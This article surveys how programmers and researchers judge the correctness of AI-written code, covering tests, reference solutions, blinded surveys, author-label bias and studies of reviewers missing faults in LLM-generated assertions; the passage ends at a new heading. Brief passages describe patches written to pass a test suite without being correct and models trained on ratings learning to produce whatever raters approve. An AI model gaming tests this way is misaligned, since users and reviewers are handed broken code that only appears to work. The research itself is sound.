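# How programmers judge whether AI-written code is correct, and what unsure and split verdicts show

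## What does it mean to say that code is correct?

A program is correct when it does what it is supposed to do. Programmers have long judged whether one another's code is correct, most often in code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. Now that AI models write much of the new code, companies and researchers also collect these judgements in bulk. A programmer reads a piece of code and answers "correct", "incorrect" or, where the form allows it, "unsure". These answers, called labels, are used to build benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI models), train new models, and decide which code to keep.

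A reviewer can't judge whether code is correct without a specification, which is a statement, written or implied, of what the code is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses Raymond Turner's definition, in which something becomes a specification once people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. This means that if the artefact doesn't match the specification, the artefact is wrong and somebody has to fix it. The entry adds that this is an idealisation. People also revise specifications, for instance when they discover that one misstates what the client wanted, so code can meet its specification and still not do what the client wanted.

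### A function for the median

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that finds the median of a list, and gets this:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers: the middle value,
    or the mean of the two middle values if the count is even."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The text in triple quotes is the specification. The two lines under it sort the numbers and pick the one at the halfway position. To check them, a programmer might write a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected results that a computer runs against the code automatically:

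| Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5] | 5 | 5 | pass |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [9, 1, 4, 7, 6] | 6 | 6 | pass |
| [1, 3, 5, 7] | 4 | 5 | fail |

With only the first three tests, the function would have looked correct. It fails the fourth because whoever wrote the code forgot about lists with an even number of values. The same two lines would be a correct version of `median_high`, a function in Python's standard library that returns the larger of the two middle values when the count is even. The Python documentation's *statistics* page gives 5 as its result for this same list.

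A patch is a proposed change to existing code, usually to fix a fault. This one replaces the last line of the function:

```python
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

If people accept the patched function as correct and start comparing other versions against it, it becomes a reference solution.

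The patched function stops with an `IndexError` when given an empty list. Python raises this error when a list has no item at the requested position. The description doesn't cover this case, and experienced programmers have disagreed about whether such an error is a fault. Python's own `median` is documented to raise an error on empty data. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library, Kruse and Harris (2015), in *Make median work for empty arrays*, treated an `IndexError` in the same situation as a bug and made the function return NaN ("not a number") instead. A reviewer may have good reasons to prefer one behaviour, but whether the patched function handles an empty list correctly remains unsettled until somebody amends the description.

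### Four ways to fix a gold label

To find out how often reviewers are right, researchers need a gold label, the answer they will treat as true. They can get one by running tests, comparing the code with a reference solution, writing a formal proof, or asking experts.

**Running tests.** A failed test shows a fault, provided the test itself is right. A passed test shows only that the code gave the expected results on the inputs tested. Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. There are usually too many possible inputs to try. For example, `median` has to work on lists of any length, and there are about 10<sup>77</sup> different lists of just four 64-bit whole numbers. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's claim. When a function has finitely many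 possible inputs, trying them all proves it correct. A function of two true-or-false values needs only four tests, but very little of the code that reviewers see can be tested this completely.

Tests are even weaker evidence of correctness when a person or program has written the code to pass them. For example, a patch to `median` might average the two middle values only when the list has exactly four items. It would pass all four tests above but fail on every list of six whose middle values differ. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, call any patch that passes a given test suite "plausible", and call it "correct" only if the program behaves as intended across everything it has to handle. They study software that generates patches and keeps those that pass, as many AI coding agents also do.

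Recent studies give some idea of how often plausible code is incorrect, though the rate depends heavily on the tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports an audit of 20,375 submissions to programming problems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 589, about 3%, that the official tests had accepted despite a verified bug, and five agents together found at least 906. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) took recorded changes from open-source projects, replaced them with versions written by large language models (LLMs), and reran each project's own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed most often, 124 times. The researchers then inspected all 212 changes by hand and found wrong code that had passed because no test covered the relevant behaviour.

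Even thorough tests can miss errors. One measure of thoroughness is branch coverage, the share of the code's branches, such as the two sides of an if statement, that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking what the line produced. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) examined formal conditions that LLMs had written for a function's output to satisfy. Of the conditions by Claude 3.7 that passed hand-written tests with full branch coverage, 9.6% proved wrong when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

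**Comparing with a reference solution.** Researchers run the candidate and the reference on many inputs and look for differences. This method finds faults that nobody thought to test for, but a difference may be permissible, as when two median functions treat the empty list differently. Wu and colleagues describe 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, 16 of which were flagged by comparison with the reference. Inspection showed that ten of those labels were mistaken and six of the alarms were false. Comparing the text of the code instead of its behaviour works less well. In another study Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct did not match the original developer's fix.

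If comparison finds no difference, one may still exist on an input nobody tried. Could a cleverer tool read both programs and decide whether they always behave alike? No tool can do it for every pair, and the proof is short. Suppose somebody had written `same(p, q)`, which always finishes and always reports correctly whether programs `p` and `q` behave alike. Take any other program, with an input for it, and wrap them in a new function:

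```python
def candidate(values):
    program(its_input)       # run it and ignore the result
    return median(values)
```

`candidate` behaves exactly like `median` if `program` eventually stops on that input, and never returns anything if `program` runs forever. So `same(candidate, median)` would reveal whether an arbitrary program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program and input, so `same` cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Meeting a given specification is usually such a property.

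The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and they can still build tools that sometimes stop without an answer or err on the side of caution.

**Formal proof.** A proof covers all inputs, which is why Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop the program and its proof together. But it needs a specification in exact mathematical terms, and somebody has to get those terms right. Suppose the specification for `median` uses a plausible condition: at most half the numbers are smaller than the result, and at most half are larger. The original, faulty function satisfies this condition on every non-empty list. For 1, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the condition allows any result from 3 to 5. One could therefore give a sound proof that the faulty function is correct on those lists, because the condition is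 too weak. Writing a formal specification also forces somebody to decide what the function should do with an empty list, but it doesn't settle which choice is right.

**Expert judgement.** A person can consider what the author of the request probably meant, notice that the description leaves a case open, and accept a solution that looks nothing like the reference. People also make mistakes, and some have a stake in the result. In research on automatic repair, the inventors of a tool often labelled its patches themselves. To get labels from people with no such stake, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools that predate today's language models. Five developers saw each patch beside the original human fix, with the source code and the failing tests, and answered "yes",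 "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were equivalent. The researchers then had to combine the five answers into one verdict, which raises further problems. As Wu and colleagues note, these developers did not maintain the projects concerned, so even full agreement among them doesn't establish what the maintainers intended.

### Why people are still asked

Tests are much cheaper than experts, and for many tasks they are the obvious place to start. But people write tests for their own purposes, and the tests may be missing or wrong.

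SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for AI coding, shows how this happens. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The model's patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed and breaks none that passed before. The model never sees those tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem report, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Because OpenAI picked tasks that models failed, we can infer little from this percentage about the benchmark as a whole.

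OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that barely check the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged and found 249 broken tasks, while the company's AI-assisted review found 200.

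Language models may eventually write tests good enough to make human judgement unnecessary, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), LLM-generated test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. The main difficulty is knowing what the right output should be. Even valid tests can miss things the developer wanted but never wrote down. *DevIntent* (2026) aims to measure this gap in code written from ambiguous requests.

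Some code is hard to run because it doesn't compile, or because it needs a machine, a database or a paid service that the reviewer lacks. Some tests in the original SWE-bench failed only because of the operating system or the version of Python.

Automated labels also depend on human ones. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Reference solutions need checking too. *CodeAssay* (2026) cites an earlier check of HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, that found 18 defects in its reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. And when developers train a model on human ratings, the model learns to produce whatever raters approve, including incorrect code they approved by mistake.

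### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer who may answer only "correct" or "incorrect" can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance means judging incorrect code to be correct. False rejection means judging correct code to be incorrect. Imagine a reviewer who labels 100 pieces of code, of which 60 are correct according to the gold label:

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers "correct" | 54 | 14 (false acceptances) |
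| Reviewer answers "incorrect" | 6 (false rejections) | 26 |

The reviewer was right about 80 of the 100 pieces of code, but was less accurate on incorrect code than on correct code. The reviewer rejected 10% of the correct code (6 of 60) and accepted 35% of the incorrect code (14 of 40). Anyone who merged everything this reviewer approved would merge 68 pieces of code, about one in five of them faulty.

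Accuracy is even more misleading when most of the code has the same label. Wu and colleagues describe a collection of 1,988 plausible patches, of which only 83 were labeled "correct". A reviewer who rejected every patch without reading it would be right almost 96% of the time, but would reject all 83 correct patches.

Errors in the gold label also carry over into both error rates. If the label for the diagram task came from its tests, an engineer's correct approval of a patch without `get_annotation` would count as a false acceptance.

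### Hard-to-evaluate answers

An answer is hard to evaluate when the available reviewers cannot settle whether its code is correct with the time, tools and knowledge they have. The same code can therefore be easy to evaluate in one situation and hard in another. A Python programmer with a computer can expose the fault in `median` in seconds, but might well miss it on paper, with only a minute to spare and in an unfamiliar language. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro gave their AI investigators more to work with by letting them search the whole project, because OpenAI had found that nearby code often clears up a request that looks ambiguous by itself.

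Even with good evidence, reviewers cannot always tell whether code is correct. An audit called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues re-examine, took AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and looked for inputs on which they behaved differently from the developer's own fix. The auditors studied 77 such patches by hand, with the developer's fix and an input that showed the difference. They judged 22 patches incorrect and four correct, and left 51 uncertain, partly because the developer's fix may itself do things that nobody asked for, so a difference from it is not necessarily a fault. A maintainer who remembered the original discussion could probably have settled some of the 51. Others may be like the empty list, where more time with the code would not help and someone has to ask the person who wanted the function.

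## How does a blinded survey of code work, and does hiding the author matter?

Reviewers' answers depend on both the code and how researchers ask about it. In a blinded survey, programmers judge code without knowing who or what wrote it. Researchers hope this keeps the programmers' opinions of AI models or particular colleagues from affecting their labels.

A small survey by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, shows most of the steps. It compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The site had banned ChatGPT's answers six days after the chatbot's release, saying that too few were correct. The study used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so the study's method is of more interest here than the scores.

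### Building the survey

Researchers who pick code by hand may pick examples that suit their hypothesis, so it is safer to set rules and sample from whatever qualifies. Xu and colleagues kept questions from 2022 about Python or Java that had an accepted answer, more than five upvotes and no images. They excluded older questions because the model, whose training data ended in September 2021, might have memorised the answers. That left 624 questions, from which they sampled 20 in each language.

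Each question came with one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT, so neither could score higher by getting easier questions. The comparison still wasn't quite even, because the person asking had accepted every human answer, while ChatGPT's answers were unselected. A survey about correctness also needs correct and incorrect code from both kinds of author. If the model wrote all the faulty code and people wrote all the correct code, a reviewer who recognised the model's style could get every label right without checking anything.

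Researchers next remove signs of origin, so that reviewers can't mark code up or down because of its author. Names, profile pictures and the "co-authored by" lines that coding agents add to their changes are easy to delete, but comments, layout and a chatbot's way of explaining things are harder to disguise. Researchers then shuffle the order, as Xu and colleagues did with each pair of answers. If the human answer always came first, reviewers would judge every ChatGPT answer against it, and might also notice the pattern.

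The reviewers have to be programmers, which is hard to ensure online. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) found that 42% of the workers on one recruitment platform who said they could program did not meet the researchers' criteria. In an earlier survey by Danilova, only 33 of 129 recruits who claimed to program gave the right output for a few lines of code that print "hello world" backwards. Without screening, guesses from people who can't program would look like real disagreement about the code.

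Screening can also remove the wrong people. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, went back to 86 people whom they had excluded from a survey of 1,048 developers for failing coding or attention questions. Judging by the rest of their answers, as many as 74 were probably genuine. Some worked in languages that look nothing like the code in the screening questions. That code, as Ryan and colleagues print it, also has a bug. A literal translation into Python would be:

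```python
def func(text):
    out = ""
    for i in range(len(text), -1, -1):
        out += text[i]
    return out
```

For the input "lorem ipsum", the expected answer is the same text backwards. But the loop makes 12 passes over 11 characters, and in Python the first pass raises an `IndexError`, so a careful reviewer could reject the answer the screeners wanted.

Chatbots can now pass these tests too. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues gave six widely used screening questions to five free chatbots. Every chatbot answered the same five questions correctly, and three also got the sixth right. Time limits make this kind of cheating harder for individuals, but not for programs with stored answers. Paying participants makes the problem worse. A health survey they describe received 73 responses in seven months, then 2,440 in three days after its organisers added a $5 gift card. The organisers discarded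 all 2,440. Ryan and colleagues recommend that researchers pay only people they already know to be developers.

Researchers also have to choose the answer scale. Xu and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5 on correctness, with separate scores for readability, clarity and other qualities. Separate scores make reviewers less likely to call code incorrect because it is ugly. But a 3 for correctness might mean that the answer was half right or that the reviewer couldn't tell. An "unsure" option would distinguish the two. Without it, a doubtful reviewer has to guess, and a reviewer who is paid only for confident answers has a reason to guess even when the option is there.

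A time limit makes reviewers' verdicts easier to compare, because one reviewer can't spend an hour on code that another judges in a minute. But if the limit is too short, the survey mostly measures reading speed. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, gave students 25 seconds to accept or reject each small change, and they took about 21 on average. The 36 students who finished could have made 2,160 decisions, 60 each, but the analysis of acceptance rates covers 1,722. Some of the others may be missing because time ran out while a reviewer was still unsure.

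Finally, researchers have to decide whether reviewers may run the code. Running it is closer to what programmers do at work, while forbidding it tests how well they read code. Either rule can make sense if it applies to everyone, but without a common rule, two reviewers may disagree only because they had different tools. Xu and colleagues barred participants from looking up the original Stack Overflow post, which would have revealed the human answer. A survey today would also need a rule about pasting the code into a chatbot, and that rule would be hard to enforce online.

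### Skipped questions

Xu and colleagues told participants to skip a question if they had already read it and its answers, or if they didn't know enough to judge. Skipping familiar questions protects the blinding, since a participant might remember the human answer. Skipping questions for lack of knowledge avoids guesses, but it also removes responses that would have been "unsure". A programmer who can't tell whether either of two answers about an unfamiliar Java library is right would probably choose "unsure" if the form allowed it. Under this rule, they leave the questionnaire blank instead, so the results cover only people who felt able to judge.

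The survey assigned two participants to each of its 40 questions, making 80 questionnaires. Participants left 14 of them blank because they felt they lacked the knowledge to answer. The percentages in the second column below are based on the other 66. The last two columns recalculate those percentages as if the 14 blanks had all been "no" or all been "yes".

| Does the answer fully address the question? | "Yes", from 66 responses | If all 14 blanks were "no" | If all 14 blanks were "yes" |
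|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 52% | 43% | 60% |
| Human answers | 84% | 69% | 87% |

Even if every blank counts against the human answers and in favour of ChatGPT's, the human answers still lead by 69% to 60%. So the skipping rule doesn't change the study's main finding for this group of participants and questions, but it does make the percentages less certain. Participants probably skipped the more obscure questions, which would leave an easier set than the one the researchers sampled. A blank also doesn't show whether the participant lacked knowledge that another programmer would have had, or whether the question was unclear to everyone. And overconfident participants, who most need an "unsure" option, are the least likely to skip.

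Screening can similarly remove doubtful reviewers. Ryan and colleagues treated frequent "I don't know" answers as a sign that a response was unusable, and upheld one exclusion for that reason. This may be sensible in a survey about working habits, but in a survey about correctness it would discard some of the evidence about which code is hard to judge.

### Can programmers tell who wrote the code?

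Hiding the author only works if reviewers can't guess who it is. After the ratings, Xu and colleagues asked participants which of the two answers came from AI, and participants were right for 86% of the questions. One said ChatGPT wrote without emotion. Another said it gave complete, high-level answers with many redundant details, while people went straight to the solution.

So the blinding largely failed, and dislike of ChatGPT may have lowered some of its scores. But some of its answers may also have deserved low scores. Participants found factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones, and a glaring error could itself have revealed that ChatGPT wrote the answer. The survey results can't separate these explanations. The guessing question did at least come last, so participants weren't already trying to identify ChatGPT's answers when they gave their ratings.

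Code without comments reveals much less about who wrote it. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) showed developers 20 functions with the comments removed, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The survey, which closed in April 2023, received 21 valid responses for Python and 23 for Java, from developers with three to five years' experience. On average, they identified the source correctly 50% of the time for Python and 49.75% for Java, about the same as chance.

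The developers leaned towards calling the code human, answering "human" for about 59% of ChatGPT's functions and about 58% of the human ones. Most of those who explained their choices mentioned coding style or logic, but these clues evidently didn't help them tell the two apart.

One group may have done well and the other badly because their tasks differed. Participants in the Stack Overflow survey saw explanations as well as code, and they knew that exactly one answer in each pair came from AI. The developers in the later study judged each function separately, without comments. The AI-written and human-written code still differed, since a classifier that Xu, Ni and colleagues trained on about 400,000 pairs could distinguish them. Programmers have now had more than three years of practice at reading AI-written code, and the models have changed, so I don't expect the 50% figure to hold today.

 

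### Does the author's label change the judgement?

Researchers test whether blinding matters by showing reviewers identical code under different labels. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 447 Microsoft engineers in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The supposed author of each piece was an entry-level or principal engineer with a gender-neutral name, and the description of the change included a sentence on whether AI had helped write the code. Every engineer saw all four combinations of seniority and AI use, randomly assigned to the four pieces of code.

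The AI label had no measurable effect. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.034 standard deviations lower with the label, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. A senior title raised ratings of competence by 0.178 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.148. Engineers thought the same code was better, more readable and more secure when a principal engineer had supposedly written it.

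These effects of seniority are small, and the job title did not change how many comments the engineers left. The job title was also more prominent than the AI label, since it stayed on screen in a header while the AI label was a single sentence in the description. Some engineers clearly noticed the AI label, because 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the rest. But Butler and colleagues didn't check how many had noticed, so the AI label may have had less effect partly because fewer people read it.

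Three earlier studies, all cited by Butler and colleagues, did find a penalty for AI or machine authorship. In the oldest, the experiment with the 25-second limit, Huang and colleagues took 60 real changes from open-source projects, all written by people, and attributed each to a man, a woman or an automated repair tool. Two groups of students saw the same changes under different labels while lying in a brain scanner. They accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's.

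The three rates differ by more than chance would readily explain, but most of the difference comes from the changes attributed to women. If the 1,722 decisions were spread evenly over the labels, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between "machine" and "man" about half the time. The students showed a clearer bias in their written answers afterwards, where they described the changes labeled "machine" as worse 23 times and as better 8 times, although no machine had written any of them.

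*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes the second study, which Phyliss Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu ran at a large Chinese technology company. The 1,026 participants rated identical Python code, supposedly written by a male or female engineer with or without AI. The AI label lowered the engineer's competence rating from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, and the drop was twice as large for women as for men. Ratings of the code itself barely differed, averaging 7.02 and 6.90.

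In the third study, *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found in every one that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants, and that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Reviewers might check code more carefully when they trust its author less, but the experiments weren't about code and didn't test this.

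### Does familiarity remove the penalty?

Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty disappears once people are used to AI. Almost 98% of the engineers in their study used it to write code. At the Chinese company, only 41% of engineers had tried its AI assistant after a year. Çıtak reports that ratings by engineers who hadn't tried it fell by 0.90 points, while ratings by those who had did not change significantly.

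This fits the explanation, but the people who adopted the tool had chosen to do so. Engineers who see AI assistance as a sign of weakness have a reason both to avoid the tool and to mark down people who use it. Their attitude would then explain their lack of familiarity, and making everyone use the tool might not change that attitude. The Microsoft experiment can't settle this, because only about ten of its participants never used AI to write code. It also differed from the Chinese study in country, date and the way it presented the label.

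Schilke and Reimann have evidence against the explanation that familiarity with AI removes the penalty. The trust penalty in their experiments was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it didn't vanish. Reimann told Ober that it persisted even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Because those experiments measured trust across many kinds of work, it remains plausible that familiarity removes the penalty in code review. To test this properly, researchers would need to show the same code and labels to the same engineers before and after they start using AI.

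Another possible explanation is that AI had a different role in each study. The label at Microsoft described AI as an assistant to a named engineer, who remained responsible for the code. The machine in the student experiment worked alone, as many coding agents now do. An engineer who is relaxed about a colleague's use of AI might still be suspicious of a change that no person wrote, but we can't tell from the Microsoft result.

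For a survey about correctness, the case for blinding rests more on seniority and other personal details than on AI. The direction of these biases is hard to predict. The students favoured changes attributed to women, whereas an earlier GitHub study cited by Butler and colleagues found that women's changes fared worse than men's when their gender was visible and better when it wasn't. Researchers therefore can't simply correct for the bias afterwards. Hiding the author is easier, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did so when it asked project maintainers to judge patches. None of these four studies measured whether labels make reviewers more or less accurate about correctness, so we still don't know how much blinding improves the verdicts.

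### What blinding takes away

Hiding the author more thoroughly may also remove more of the evidence reviewers use to judge the code. When Huang and colleagues asked students what they had looked at, the most common answers included the quality of the comments and whether they matched the code. Removing comments makes an AI author harder to recognise, but reviewers lose this evidence. Without its description, the faulty `median` function could pass for a correct `median_high`. A survey can supply the specification separately, but comments inside the code may also record assumptions, for example that a list is never empty.

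Researchers could instead put all the code into one format and rewrite the comments in one style. This keeps more of the information, but somebody has to check that the rewriting hasn't introduced or hidden a fault. Reviewers may still recognise how an author approaches a problem, such as a model's choice of algorithm or a colleague's unusual habits.

Knowing the author can also be useful. Xu, Ni and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written code often misuses library functions. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code may look up every library call, while a blinded reviewer might trust a familiar-looking name. In ordinary code review, a reviewer can also read the earlier discussion or ask the author what a line is for. Blinded reviewers usually can't do either, so they may miss faults that they would catch at work, or answer "unsure" when one message to the author would have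 settled the question.

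## How often are experienced programmers right, and which errors do they miss?

In an experiment published in July 2026, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*). An assertion is a line of code that states something a function's result must satisfy, and it stops the program with an error if the result doesn't. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

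At these error rates, a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. About half of all the assertions in the experiment were correct, and among those the programmers approved, only about 59% were. If 90 of every 100 assertions were correct, a reviewer with the same error rates would approve 72, including five incorrect ones, and reject 28, including 23 correct ones. Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help find the mistakes, because the programmers in the experiment were equally sure of their right and wrong answers.

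Earlier researchers had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write assertions for the functions in HumanEval. Kaufman and colleagues chose 26 functions for which the models had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, so the errors were ones that models had made. Each participant judged ten assertions, some with an explanatory comment. Participants saw the function and its description, assumed that the function was correct, and said whether the assertion accurately described what the function did.

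The researchers counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right result, even if it also let wrong results through. Some participants may have answered "no" because a correct assertion seemed too weak, which would make the 73.9% look worse than it should. A separate question about completeness let them report this weakness, but probably didn't remove the problem entirely.

About two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and most had between one and ten years' experience. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. The participants' mean age was 27, so the group probably included few people with decades of experience, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

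### An assertion that almost everyone accepted

The widest gap was for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists."""
    shared = set()
    for x in a:
        for y in b:
            if x == y:
                shared.add(x)
    return sorted(list(shared))
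```

About 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion for this function. Only 10% noticed that this one is faulty:

```python
assert result == sorted([value for value in a
                         if value in b and result.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion goes through `a`, keeps the values that meet two conditions, and compares the sorted list with the function's result. Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1], and the assertion then does this:

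| Value from `a` | Is it in `b`? | Times it occurs in the result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 2 | no | 0 | no |

The assertion computes [1, 1], so it rejects the correct result, [1]. The condition `result.count(value) == 1` doesn't remove duplicates, though it looks as if it does, because it counts values in the result and the duplicates are in `a`. A correct result contains each value the two lists share exactly once, so the count is 1 for all of them.

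The faulty assertion passes both examples in the function's description, so working through them wouldn't have exposed the error. In one example, the number 5 occurs twice, but only in the second list, which the assertion never goes through. The other has no duplicates.

A function that always returned an empty list would pass even the correct assertion, which checks only that every element of the result is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. Participants tended to rate assertions that caught more bugs as more complete, but the correlation was only 0.18.

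For a follow-up study, the researchers picked the three functions with the widest gaps and the two with the narrowest:

| What the function does | Recognised the correct assertion | Caught the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the shared elements of two lists | 92.3% | 10.0% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 76.9% | 17.6% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18.2% | 82.4% |
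| Checks that three numbers are whole and one is the sum of the others | 82.4% | 75.0% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61.1% | 60.0% |

Programmers don't always lean towards acceptance, since most rejected both assertions for the brackets function. These percentages are rough because the experiment collected only 737 responses for 52 assertions, or about 14 each. The 10% for `common` is therefore probably one or two people. The researchers also chose the first three functions for their extreme results, so a repeat would probably find smaller gaps.

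### How programmers looked for faults

Ten more programmers judged assertions for these five functions while thinking aloud. Kaufman and colleagues identified five strategies in what they said:

- **Clause comparison:** matching each requirement in the function with a part of the assertion.
- **Logic walk-through:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
- **Positive examples:** working through an input and result that the assertion accepts.
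- **Negative examples:** working through an input and result that make it fail.
- **Intuition:** deciding that the assertion seems right or wrong without checking it systematically.

Comparing the description with the assertion clause by clause worked well for the function about three whole numbers, where one participant noticed that the assertion never checked whether the numbers were whole. It works badly for `common`, whose description asks for elements that are common, sorted and unique. The faulty assertion contains `value in b`, `sorted` and `== 1`, so it seems to cover every requirement, and a programmer who only compares clauses will find nothing missing.

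A negative example is a correct result that the assertion rejects, and one is enough to prove the assertion faulty. For the function that finds the largest even number, one participant tried the range from 3 to 3. The function correctly returns −1 because the range has no even number, but the assertion would fail. Participants used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and were checking it. Programmers may therefore never try a negative example on a faulty assertion they don't suspect.

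This may also explain the response times in the main experiment. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time, 103 and 108 seconds. Programmers who caught a fault may have spent some of the extra 26 seconds confirming it after they had spotted it. If so, a longer time limit would help people catch faults less than the difference suggests.

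Participants did worst when they relied on intuition. They were wrong in seven of the 12 judgements they made that way, compared with four of the other 38. They may have fallen back on intuition when an assertion was too hard to work out, so intuition may not have caused all seven errors. Overall, the ten participants were right in 39 of 50 judgements, a better rate than the main group's. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them more careful, but the group was small and saw only assertions with accurate comments.

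### Comments raise confidence more than accuracy

Before collecting data, Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help programmers judge assertions. They found no significant improvement, even from comments that described the assertion exactly. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer when they had an exact comment.

Incomplete comments may have made participants somewhat less accurate. An incomplete comment on the correct assertion for `common` mentions that the elements are in both lists and that the result is sorted, but leaves out that the elements must be unique. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with comments like this and 62.7% with no comment, yet they were more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). One plausible reason is that everything in an incomplete comment is true, so a reader can confirm that each statement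 matches the assertion and stop before checking what the comment leaves out.

The evidence for higher confidence is stronger than the evidence for lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons.

Comments can also make programmers use more of an AI model's code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 JavaScript programmers to try to solve a problem from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The programmers then received GPT-4's solution, either with or without comments, and could revise their own code. Those who received comments ended up with code more similar to GPT-4's, even when the comments themselves were ignored. Neither expertise nor attitude to AI made a significant difference.

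All the AI solutions in that experiment were correct, so adopting them was reasonable. We therefore can't tell from its results whether comments also lead people to adopt faulty code. Those results and the confidence result together make this seem likely, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with incorrect solutions to find out.

Reviewers in a blinded survey may lose little if the survey removes comments that only restate the code, like those in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The experiment didn't test comments that record assumptions.

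### From assertions to whole programs

The 49% figure is a poor estimate of how many faulty programs reviewers would catch, because the participants judged assertions, not whole programs. An assertion has a lot of logic in one or two lines, and the participants could compare it with a correct function. A reviewer of a whole program usually has only a description to compare it with. A program also has more places where a fault could be, though a reviewer who can run the code may find some faults quickly.

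*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with similar results and a task closer to code review. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. Complexity did not explain why people missed faulty assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' data, but those assertions were all short, while Singh and colleagues deliberately varied complexity.

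### Choosing the better of two programs

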